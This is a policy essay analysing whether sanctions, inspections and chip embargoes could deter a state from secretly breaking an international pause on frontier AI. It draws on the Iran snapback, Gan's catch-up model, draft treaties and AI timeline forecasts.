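The UN first imposed sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme in December 2006, and Iran agreed to interim limits only in November 2013. The harshest measures, against its oil exports and banks, dated from 2012, so the most effective pressure may have taken less than two years. That was still longer than the year the deal would allow, even without counting the time for detection and diplomacy.

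Supporters replied that inspectors at Iran's declared plants would notice a breakout within days or weeks, leaving most of the year to respond. They added that uranium for one bomb still has to be made into a weapon, and that a year was several times longer than Iran's breakout time without a deal. They also didn't rely on sanctions alone, because a year was plenty of time to prepare air strikes. With this last reply they largely conceded the argument about sanctions, much as Amadori did when he defended the middle-powers plan.

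The negotiators also tried to speed up the penalty. Normally any permanent member of the Security Council can veto new sanctions. Under the deal's "snapback" procedure, the old UN sanctions would return automatically 30 days after a participant reported a serious breach, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could no longer protect Iran with their own vetoes.

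Iran began to exceed the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in July 2019, but Britain, France and Germany did not start the procedure to restore UN sanctions until 28 August 2025, more than six years later. By July 2024, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken was already estimating that Iran could produce enough fissile material for a bomb in one or two weeks. Once started, the procedure took 30 days, as its designers had intended, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia and China tried to postpone the deadline, failed, and then refused to recognise the sanctions.

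Six years overstates how long governments need to react to a clear-cut violation, because the United States had left the deal in 2018, Iran presented its breaches as a response, and the Europeans held back in the hope of rescuing the agreement. Still, the snapback did not shorten the longest stage, which was the decision to begin. It removed the veto and fixed a date for the sanctions, but a government still had to trigger it, and the Europeans put that off for years.

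### Gan's model of the response window

The limits on Iran's centrifuges were supposed to keep its breakout time at a year or more for a decade. An AI agreement might not keep the warning time steady even if everyone complied. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause in frontier AI between a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, but neither may use it to build more capable models. The follower then resumes development in secret while the leader stays paused, and Gan asks how long the follower would need to catch up.

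The follower advances in two ways: through its own research and through diffusion, meaning the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it is fast when the gap is wide and fades as the gap closes. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed $a$, the catch-up time is

$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

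Here $G_0$ is the gap in capability when the leader stops, and $\delta$ is the share of that gap that diffusion closes each month, 10.6% in Gan's main example. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but by the end the follower depends almost entirely on its own slow research, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month lead.

In the full model, a country's own research also speeds up as its compute grows. The returns diminish, but research capacity still doubles every year. A follower that cheats later therefore has more chips to close the same gap. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, even though neither country's models have improved.

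The leader keeps its lead only if it restarts in time:

$$\min\{D+\ell,\;R\} \;<\; T_{\text{catch}}(d)$$

$D$ is the time to detect the violation, $\ell$ is the time to implement the response, and $T_{\text{catch}}(d)$ is the catch-up time for a violation that starts $d$ months into the pause. $R$ is the time left in the pause, which matters because the leader will restart on schedule if the pause is about to end. Gan has no separate terms for attribution and decision, so the time a real government takes for both would have to be counted in $D$ or $\ell$. A system that detects cheating within ten months is fast enough for a violation at the start of the pause, but if the violation started a year later, the follower would overtake the leader before being caught.

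He then asks how much monitoring would deter the follower. Each country values the agreement at 2.5 units, an open race at 1.0 and an unanswered secret advance at 3.2. A violator caught within the response window gets only the value of an open race. With these values, the follower complies if its chance of being caught in that window is at least 32%. Inspectors' findings arrive at random, so a shorter window requires more frequent findings to give the same chance. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains from having the agreement instead of an open race.

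| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

Once the value falls below 1.0, both countries would rather race. That happens at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months.

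If the response takes one month to carry out, the last workable review date moves earlier, to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. The catch-up time shrinks by only about a quarter of a month for each month the agreement lasts, so the agreement must end about four months earlier to make up for each month of delay.

Sanctions may be too slow to support the agreement. The catch-up time starts at 12 months and the agreement requires 6.89 months, so a response that took more than about five months to work would make the agreement unworkable from the first day. Development could restart quickly because the chips are already running, while sanctions that began a month after detection might still take a year or two to do their damage.

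Restarting is the only response to a violation in Gan's model. Iklé would have called this a *restorative* measure, because it returns both sides to where they would have been without an agreement, and he thought such measures deterred poorly. Roberts quotes his summary of the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In Gan's example, a violator caught in time ends up even, with the same payoff of 1.0 it would have had in an open race. It is still deterred because it loses an agreement worth 2.5. Iklé's objection therefore applies mainly to a state that never valued the agreement much.

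He expected more from *punitive* measures that go beyond restoring the balance, and Gan's numbers suggest he was right. If a violator caught in time also suffered sanctions worth one unit, a 22% chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. The necessary window would shrink from 6.89 months to about 4.4, and the agreement would last until about month 30. However, this extension assumes that the violator feels the whole penalty, and Gan's model excludes any punishment after a successful breakout. The model assumes the timing argument's third premise, that costs matter little after the crossing, so it can't be evidence for that premise.

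### How far to trust the model

The exact dates deserve little confidence. Gan calls his inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement workable through month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting.

A stronger follower is also harder to deter. Gan considers a rival that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and doesn't depend on diffusion. It would need 4.4 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 2.37 months after a year. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for at the baseline cost. Restricting the rival's hardware lengthens the catch-up time, but that is denial rather than punishment.

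Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In his main example, a leader that waits out the full 36-month pause loses its lead to the cheating follower but still reaches the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. If the goal were to reach that level first, the follower's violation would have failed. Being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

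The threat to restart might not be credible either. In the scenario from which Gan takes his timings, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe and a 36-month pause about 2%. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter cheating. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous. Sanctions avoid this problem because the sender doesn't have to build anything dangerous to impose them, which is an argument for having them ready even if they are slow.

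The finding that the window in Gan's model shrinks as chips accumulate seems more reliable than the specific dates. If chips keep accumulating during a pause, a response time that was adequate in the first year may be too slow by the third. The parties could stop the window from shrinking by adding no more chips, but they would forgo the ordinary uses of those chips.

### Deadlines in the draft agreements

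Scher and colleagues set tight deadlines for the early steps. Under their draft, a state accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. They borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation, and say that even five may prove too long. The Iran deal's written procedure was much slower.

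| Step | Iran deal | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a complaint | About 35 days of consultations | Acknowledgement in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days |
| Entering a suspected site | Up to 24 days | 24 hours after the Executive Council calls for an inspection |
| Imposing the penalty | UN sanctions return after 30 days unless the Security Council votes otherwise | The Executive Council can call for sanctions; no deadline |

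The steps without deadlines are likely to take the longest. An inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and the inspection clause doesn't exclude the accused state from the decision. If China suspected an American site, the United States could apparently keep inspectors out by withholding its agreement. Either country could act alone without waiting for an official finding, because each has its own intelligence services and the draft entitles both to all the information the agreement's technical body collects. But a penalty imposed that way would be harder to justify to other countries.

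The draft requires sanctions to come before force, except in emergencies and time-sensitive situations. A violator 18 months from decisive capability seems to fall under this exception. If the sender judged that sanctions could not work in the time left, it could go straight to force, and the exception would cover the cases in which the timing argument is strongest.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects any penalty to have less effect. He describes two kinds of enforcement in existing proposals. One is sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, as in most treaties. The other is shared keys that let signatories shut down each other's AI infrastructure. He makes the pessimistic assumption that the keys won't exist. In that case, he thinks the great powers would face only minor material costs for a violation and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

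The two drafts also differ on how much notice a state must give before it leaves. Finke proposes four months, about the time taken by the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that signatories can react if an outsider starts to catch up. Scher and colleagues require 12 months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Longer notice gives everyone else more time to prepare a response, but it also makes secret cheating more attractive to a state that wants to leave quickly.

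### Four ways to shorten the delay

The snapback suggests one remedy, which is to make penalties automatic unless somebody stops them. Scher and colleagues mention a hardware version, in which locks on new AI chips stop them from working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. A government worried about a rival would only have to withhold its approval. Each large cluster could also have a kill switch that the other side can operate, and four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches. These devices would cut implementation time to almost nothing. They would do less to speed up detection, because a hidden programme could use older chips without locks.

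A second approach is to draft the sanctions in advance. Before any violation, a coalition could agree on the legal texts and on which banks and goods to cover, which might save weeks or months of bargaining. Publishing the list would make the threat clearer, but a potential violator could use it to decide what to stockpile. The coalition could instead announce only how severe the sanctions would be, though a large coalition might struggle to keep the details secret for long.

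Deposits would deal with both the response delay and the build-up period. Each state would place assets under the control of others and lose them if it broke the agreement, so the whole penalty would take effect on one day. Russia had a deposit of sorts in the reserves that Western governments froze in 2022, and it still went to war. A deposit also deters only up to its value. A state that expects a decisive advantage might write off even a few hundred billion dollars, while a deposit large enough to worry it might be more than any parliament would approve. Scher and colleagues suggest moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which is more promising because a violator would lose the machines it needed as well as their value.

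The parties could also set the limits well below the threshold, so that the sanctions process starts while a violator is still far from decisive capability. MIRI's draft does this by prohibiting training runs above $10^{24}$ operations, a quarter of what MIRI estimates DeepSeek used to train R1, and requiring approval for runs a hundred times smaller. If the limit adds two years to the time a violator needs, sanctions have two more years to take effect. A more drastic version would destroy existing AI chips and close the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think that might put a rogue state a decade or more from superintelligence, but they don't think the benefit clearly justifies losing every use of AI chips.

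A low limit gives the sender more time to respond but less reason to respond severely. A state that trains a model slightly above the limit has done nothing very dangerous yet, and its trading partners may not want to seriously damage their own economies to punish it. Lower limits also cover smaller data centres, which satellites may miss.

### False alarms and consent

All of this assumes that the accusation is true. Gan explicitly assumes that inspectors' findings are public and always correct. Suppose instead that intelligence agencies examine 1,000 suspicious sites in a country each year, that one hides a real violation, and that their methods wrongly flag 1% of the innocent ones. They would flag about ten innocent sites along with the guilty one. Inspecting all 11 would use more than half of the 20 challenge inspections a year that MIRI's draft allows in one country.

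If sanctions followed automatically from an alarm, most would punish states that had complied. A false alarm could be even worse in Gan's model, where the leader responds by restarting development, because it would end the pause and begin a race though no one had cheated. A government that already wanted to leave the agreement could also raise a false alarm on purpose.

This makes consent harder to obtain. The countries that designed the snapback for Iran accepted it partly because it could never be used against them. Iran was the only target, and five of the six powers negotiating with it had permanent seats on the Security Council. In an agreement between the United States and China, each would give its main rival the power to start sanctions against it. Finke warns that a state is more likely to break an agreement if it feels it has surrendered too much sovereignty. An automatic penalty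 strong enough to deter cheating could therefore lead some states to cheat, or keep them from signing.

A compromise would be to automate only the measures that are easy to reverse. If inspectors couldn't account for what a cluster was doing, its owner would switch it off until they could, as MIRI's draft already requires. A false alarm would leave chips idle for some days, while broad sanctions would still require a finding of a violation.

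Hidden sites need a different trigger, and refusing entry to inspectors may be the best one available. Everyone can see a refusal within a day, and the sender would not have to prove what the chips were doing. An innocent state can avoid the penalty by letting inspectors in, though it may have military secrets inside that it would rather not show. For this to work between the United States and China, the accused state must not be able to block an inspection order, so MIRI's consensus rule would have to be dropped.

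## When a state might expect decisive AI capability, and whether sanctions would matter afterwards

A sender that responds within days of a violation could still be too late if the violator is nearly finished. The second premise of the timing argument is that the violator expects to cross the threshold before sanctions do most of their damage. The third is that the violator expects the costs to matter little once it has crossed.

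A state could plausibly expect to have decisive AI capability within two years, or expect sanctions to stop mattering once it has that capability. Holding both expectations is harder, because they tend to rely on different definitions of "decisive". A state might train an extraordinary model within two years and still need foreign machine parts and foreign customers. If it considers its capability decisive only once it can do without them, two years is probably too short.

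### What the violator has to achieve

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the idea to any AI that would let whoever controls it take control of others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. The definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) also requires the advantage to last indefinitely.

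*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A violator that only wants to escape sanctions could settle for subnuclear dominance, which might be enough to make other governments resume trade.

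In the timing argument, the violator has crossed the threshold when its leaders believe that the AI, factories and weapons they already have would let them defeat or outlast any attempt to punish them, and that no other state will catch up soon enough to change this.

Whether a violator's AI capability is decisive depends on its lead over other states as well as on its own progress. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

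Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people in every cognitive field, is a different milestone from decisive capability. If two rivals both have AGI, neither dominates the other. A narrower system that could shut down an enemy's power grid, however, might be decisive by itself.

Automated AI research is one route to the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "intelligence recursion" for AIs designing their successors without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at a hundred times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. When a state starts a recursion, it has a good chance of pulling far ahead but has not yet done so.

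A lead on benchmarks is the weakest evidence of decisive capability. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney estimated in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China was about six months behind the United States, which had been ahead since 2022. That lead had not let the United States dictate anything to China.

### What forecasters have put dates on

Forecasters have given dates for several milestones on the way to the threshold, but not for the threshold itself. The earliest dates come from people close to the industry. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Futures Project later reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. OpenAI set a target for an automated AI researcher in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Miles Brundage, formerly a policy lead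 at OpenAI, gave a date for computer-based work in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

Larger groups tend to give later dates. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its own panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. (Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events.)

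| Source | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues | AI can do most economically valuable computer-based tasks | By 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Median of mid-2028 |
| 2023 survey, cited by Rendall and colleagues | AI outperforms people at nearly all tasks | 50% chance by 2047 |
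| Forecasting Research Institute | AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 |

Much of the 20-year spread comes from the definitions, since replacing one company's programmers is a far smaller achievement than outdoing nine in ten professionals in every desk job. OpenAI's date is also a goal it has set itself, while the institute's medians are forecasts that assume such AI will arrive this century. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A leader can therefore find respectable support for believing either that success is close or that it is decades away.

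A government can estimate its time to threshold by taking the expected date of a milestone and adding the stages that follow. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that most projections allow months to years for a recursion to produce superintelligence. Suppose leaders expect automated coding by mid-2028, about 20 months from late 2026, then add a year for the AI to reach superintelligence and 18 months to turn it into working weapons and factories. Decisive advantage is then a little over four years away. The average sanctions episode does its full damage within about two years, so the violator would bear full sanctions for about two more years before crossing the threshold. If the same leaders thought automated coding was itself the threshold, they would expect to cross it in about 20 months, before the sanctions had fully built up.

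All these forecasts concern companies working openly at full speed. A secret programme would probably be slower, because it would have only the chips it could hide and couldn't advertise for staff. But it might start closer to the goal, because the time to threshold is counted from the day of the violation, and an agreement signed in 2029 might freeze AI at a much more advanced level than today's. Gan's catch-up times don't show how long a cheating state would need to reach decisive capability, since it could overtake a paused rival long before it could dominate anyone.

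### What governments appear to believe

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers expect from AI, regardless of what it can actually do. The second premise holds only if a violator's leaders have a fairly definite idea of when they will finish.

American officials talk about winning at AI without saying when they expect to win. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and he told reporters much the same after Shenzhen. His administration's AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and says that the United States and its allies must win. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. That is a goal someone could reach, but the commission's advice doesn't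 bind the president. In the other statements, "winning" could mean selling more chips and software than China.

American chip policy doesn't suggest a deadline either. A government that expected a decisive race to end within two years would be very unlikely to sell its main rival the chips to compete in it. Yet, as Rendall and colleagues note, the United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The Commerce Department then tightened access to advanced chips in November 2026. Chip makers lobby hard for these sales, so some officials may privately expect a decisive race but have lost the argument over exports.

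Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concludes that American-linked actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is trying to do so. Delaney adds that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of language model can grow into superintelligence.

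The best evidence to the contrary is a company's plan. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Foreign governments may not distinguish such a plan from state policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go, as a sign of American state power, though a private company had built it.

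Hendrycks and Khoja think it safe to assume that Chinese analysts understand the strategic stakes as well as American ones do. Delaney is less sure, giving about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He worries that the Chinese establishment may find talk of decisive advantage too futuristic. His estimate covers only what China would fear from a rival, and it gives no date. Still, a government with that fear could easily imagine the power it would gain if it alone developed superintelligence.

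A government that expected decisive AI capability by a particular date would have good reason to hide that expectation, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no such government exists. The timing argument also concerns a government that has signed an agreement against superintelligence and then secretly started to build it. Its leaders have presumably accepted that the technology is possible, and they probably think they are close. The evidence on present beliefs suggests that such governments are rare today, but not that sanctions would deter one if it appeared.

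### How the crossing could end the costs

The residual penalty (the sanctions costs that remain after the crossing) would fall to zero if the violator could force the senders to lift the sanctions. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that superintelligence might produce a cyberweapon able to destroy a country's critical infrastructure without warning, or a missile defence that leaves an enemy unable to strike back. It might also find the submarines and mobile launchers on which nuclear deterrence depends. They think the greatest advantage would be speed, because the state with superintelligence would develop each later weapon before anybody else. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" in which the first state to build superintelligence could use threats or war to shut down every other AI programme. Although it is difficult to force a country to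 trade, a government threatened with the loss of its power grid would probably reopen its ports.

Economic growth could have a similar effect without any threats. Patell and Guest observe that if AI causes massive growth, sums that look very large today might seem trivial later. The average sanctions episode leaves output per head about 2.8% lower, and an economy growing by 10% a year would make that up in under four months. This reasoning applies better to a fixed loss, such as confiscated reserves, than to an embargo, which takes away a share of what the country could have produced. An economy growing that fast may also need more foreign ore and machinery than before.

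The senders might also lift the sanctions because they wanted access to new medicines or cheap AI labour. US sanctions on India and Pakistan are a modest precedent. The United States imposed them after both countries tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, and soon began to ease them. It lifted the remaining penalties for testing in September 2001, even though neither country had gained a decisive advantage over anyone, because it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan more than it wanted to go on punishing them.

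### Promises the violator could not be held to

Before gaining decisive AI capability, a violator might try to escape sanctions by promising to share the benefits afterwards or to leave other countries alone. But a state about to become much stronger can't credibly promise restraint. Patell and Guest cite a 2006 paper by the political scientist Robert Powell as the standard account of how such a shift in power can turn bargaining into conflict, even between governments that know everything about each other.

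An example with invented numbers shows why. The violator and the senders divide benefits worth 100 units a year for ten years. If the senders act forcefully now, they can secure 60 units a year and leave the violator 40, but each side loses a total of 100 units in the struggle. The senders end up with 500 and the violator with 300. A peaceful split of 55 units a year for the senders and 45 for the violator would give them 550 and 450, so both sides would prefer it.

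However, the violator will cross the threshold at the end of the first year. From then on, the senders could get only 10 units a year by resisting, and the violator would have no reason to leave them more. If they wait, they could collect at most all 100 units in the first year and 10 in each of the next nine, or 190 in total. They therefore do better to act now, even though both sides would have preferred a bargain.

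The result depends on the size of the shift. If the senders could still secure 50 units a year after the crossing, they could collect up to 550 by waiting, and the violator could buy them off.

Powell's problem supports the third premise, because other states cannot penalise a state that they cannot hold to its promises. Delaney is sceptical of much in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but he accepts this point. He finds it hard to imagine a commitment that the United States could make before gaining a decisive advantage and that would still bind it once normal international pressure had stopped working. One option he considers is to build AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block any attempt to train a model without that rule, but he doubts that a government would restrict itself so tightly.

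Patell and Guest add that intentions can change along with power. Leaders who sincerely promise restraint may be out of office when the time comes to keep the promise, or may find dominance more tempting once they can have it. But Patell and Guest don't think reassurance is hopeless. Other states may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the state making the promise will achieve one, or that it would use one against them. Given such doubts, even an imperfect promise might be enough to prevent a drastic response.

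Senders who share the violator's view of the threshold also expect to have little influence later, so they have a strong reason to impose their heaviest penalties immediately rather than build up over three years. They might go beyond penalties, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals in this position to sabotage the programme. The more widely governments believe the third premise, the less a violator can count on the slow response described in the first.

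### Why sanctions might outlast it

*Superintelligence Strategy* and its critics at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) disagree mainly about whether any state would get so far ahead. In their 2025 critique, Wildeford and Delaney argued that superintelligence need not lead to world domination, because capabilities might never jump suddenly enough to give one country a large lead. They thought China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and that rivals could protect enough of their nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

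Hendrycks and Khoja replied that a lead of a few months could grow once AI takes over AI research. If progress sped up tenfold, a state six months ahead would have a lead equal to five years of progress at the old pace. A defender of the paper made a similar point in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's post, and agreed with them that the gap between countries is what matters. Delaney's later article accepts that a small lead could expand rapidly. The remaining dispute is mostly about how fast automated research would go and whether it would soon run into diminishing returns, and no evidence so far settles either question.

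Theft of a leading state's AI models could shrink its lead, however fast its research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a capable state. But a thief also needs enough chips to run and improve the stolen model, and Delaney notes that China might not have them.

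Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how such doubts could change the decision to race. In a simple two-player game, they first value mutual restraint at 3 for each side and racing alone at 4. They then lower the 4 to 3 to account for the chance that the racer gains no decisive advantage, so racing alone is no longer better than restraint. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but a potential violator could reason in the same way.

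The critics' six-month figure applies when both countries are racing. Under an agreement, complying states would pause development until they learned that another state had cheated. If a violator worked in secret for ten months before they found out, they would resume about ten months behind. They may have plenty of chips and be able to steal the violator's model, so they could catch up quickly. Still, an agreement that every other state obeyed would give a violator a better chance of a long lead than it has today.

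Even a state with a long lead might be unable to threaten a nuclear power. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to end the ability of nuclear-armed states to destroy each other's cities. A perfect first strike or a perfect defence would be extremely complex, and nobody could test it under real conditions. Other states could disconnect their command systems from outside networks or smuggle small weapons into the attacker's country in advance.

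Fearon's case is strong where a country's survival is at stake, but a dispute over sanctions may not threaten anyone's survival. Governments are unlikely to fire nuclear missiles to defend their right to refuse trade, so a violator with subnuclear dominance could try smaller threats, such as repeated cyberattacks on banks. A coalition of middle powers would be especially exposed because most of them have no nuclear weapons.

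Before it could threaten anyone in this way, the violator would have to turn its model into usable power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think this is unlikely to happen quickly because earlier general-purpose technologies took a long time to change the military balance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and robotics is advancing slowly. An AI might quickly design a better drone, but the state would still need motors and machine tools to build it, and sanctions can delay those supplies.

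Suppose the violator finishes its model in month 18 and needs another 18 months to build what the model has designed. It would finish building in month 36, just as sanctions take full effect in the opening case. Cyberweapons are the main exception to this delay, because they don't need a factory. A violator that hopes to escape sanctions soon after training its model would probably have to rely on cyberweapons.

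The senders may also keep their sanctions in place. Delaney distinguishes a decisive advantage, which would almost certainly let a state get its way in the end, from an "overwhelming" one, which would let it do so with almost no effort or loss. A violator whose advantage was decisive but not overwhelming might decide that forcing dozens of countries to trade with it wasn't worth the effort. Patell and Guest suggest that other states may expect the advantage to be temporary, which would give a coalition a reason to keep the sanctions until its members caught up.

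North Korea's experience shows that finishing a forbidden programme does not necessarily end sanctions. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and made them much heavier in 2016 and 2017, after several more tests. Nuclear weapons made the country harder to attack, but they did not help it trade. North Korea had nothing its customers badly needed, whereas a state with superintelligent AI might have a great deal to sell.

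Violators should expect asset freezes to outlast trade embargoes, provided that the countries imposing the sanctions can still refuse a demand to lift them. An embargo costs those countries trade every year, and companies in each of them will press for an exception. Frozen reserves cost them much less to hold.

### A lead of four months

A violator that finishes first but doesn't stay ahead for long is a difficult case for both sides of the argument. Suppose it completes a superintelligent model in month 18. Its main rival, a member of the sanctioning coalition, abandons the agreement when it learns of the violation and has an equal model by month 22. As in the opening case, sanctions have reached half their full weight when the violator finishes, and they reach 61% by the time the rival catches up.

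If the violator spends its four-month lead building weapons, it will probably run out of time. With progress ten times faster than before, the lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace, and the violator's designs could be far better than the rival's. But the rival would reach each stage four months later, and the violator would have produced few of the new weapons by then.

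The violator could bargain instead. For four months it would be the only country with a superintelligent AI, and it could offer access to any government that dropped the sanctions. Some would accept, especially those facing an epidemic or a financial crisis that the AI might help with. Others would wait for the second supplier if they knew it was coming. The violator would probably win back part of its trade before month 22 and have much less to offer after that.

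The rival's success could also help the violator. Once another major power has built the same kind of system, the agreement has failed, and coalition members may see little point in enforcing it. The costs of sanctions would then fade, so in a sense the third premise would be true, but the violator would not have the lasting advantage that was supposed to justify the violation.

To keep its lead, the violator would have to use the four months to stop the rival from catching up, perhaps with a cyberattack on its data centres. If this worked, the lead might last for years and nobody would be able to enforce the sanctions. But the violator's leaders would be attacking a major power, possibly a nuclear one, with tools they had never used in war and on the advice of a model a few weeks old. If the attack failed, they would face a rival with equal capability and a much stronger reason to punish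 them than the treaty violation alone.

A government would have to weigh all this when deciding whether to start, 18 months before it reached decisive capability and without knowing whether its lead would last four months or four years. To expect the sanctions to end, it would have to count on a long lead or be willing, as some governments might be, to attack during a short one. A government that broke the agreement only because it feared falling behind would have to expect the sanctions to continue for some time after it had finished.

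## Sanctions that slow the AI programme itself

The calculations so far have mostly kept the violator's schedule fixed while sanctions built up. The fifth premise of the timing argument is that sanctions do not delay the crossing. This is roughly true of a ban on buying the violator's steel, but a ban on selling it computing power may delay the crossing.

Cutting off AI chips might cost the violator's economy very little in the first year. But if the programme needs those chips, losing them will delay it, no matter how little its leaders care about the cost. Denial can therefore work before the build-up period ends.

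A sanction that cuts off an input to the AI programme starts to slow it only when the violator's stocks of that input run out. A programme that finishes before then loses no time, so how soon each measure takes effect depends mostly on how much of the input the violator already holds.

### From rented computers to chip factories

Cutting off remote access to computing power takes effect sooner than any other sanction on the AI programme. A company that rents computing power can't stockpile it, so its work stops the day the data centre closes its account. *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, carried by the Hindustan Times, reports that many Chinese labs trained models in data centres in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. When the United States moved to end this in November 2026, the labs began looking for capacity in America and Europe through local entities without obvious ties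 to China. Industry insiders thought they would struggle to find clusters large enough for training. Cutting off remote access works best against careless violators, because a careful one would probably train at home anyway to avoid the risk that a foreign operator might notice a forbidden run.

Stopping chip deliveries takes longer to slow the programme because the violator keeps the chips it already has. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the world's frontier AI chips to China. A government that needed 100,000 for a secret programme could divert them from chatbots and shopping sites.

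A sanctioned state could also smuggle chips or make its own. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. A state expecting a decisive advantage would pay that, but it might not find enough racks. Insiders quoted by the Hindustan Times say that China has built several large clusters from smuggled hardware, but that these fall far short of what its labs need for training.

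According to Tom's Hardware, Chinese companies will obtain up to 3.5 million domestically designed AI chips in 2026, against demand well above 5 million. Foreign factories make about a million of these chips, so a coalition that closed those factories to China would cut the supply to about 2.5 million. Most of the chips are weaker than Nvidia's best, but DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If the training succeeds, an embargo on foreign chips would slow a Chinese programme without stopping it.

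Withholding parts and maintenance acts more slowly still. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that chips break down with use and go out of date, so a state that can't replace them will have fewer over time. If one chip in ten failed each year, about 85% would still be running after 18 months, and a programme planned for 18 months of steady computing would finish about seven weeks late. A chip factory is more exposed than a data centre because its machines need regular servicing and it uses up chemicals and parts every day. It is unclear how long a factory could run without its foreign suppliers, and this would depend on the spares it had stored.

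Blocking chipmaking equipment is the slowest of these sanctions to take effect. A new machine must be installed and tested before it produces anything useful, so withholding it would barely slow a programme that will finish in 18 months. Over a decade, it may be the strongest measure. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Hindustan Times puts China at least ten years behind the United States in making the best chips. Equipment controls that begin years before a violation help determine how many chips the violator has when the violation starts.

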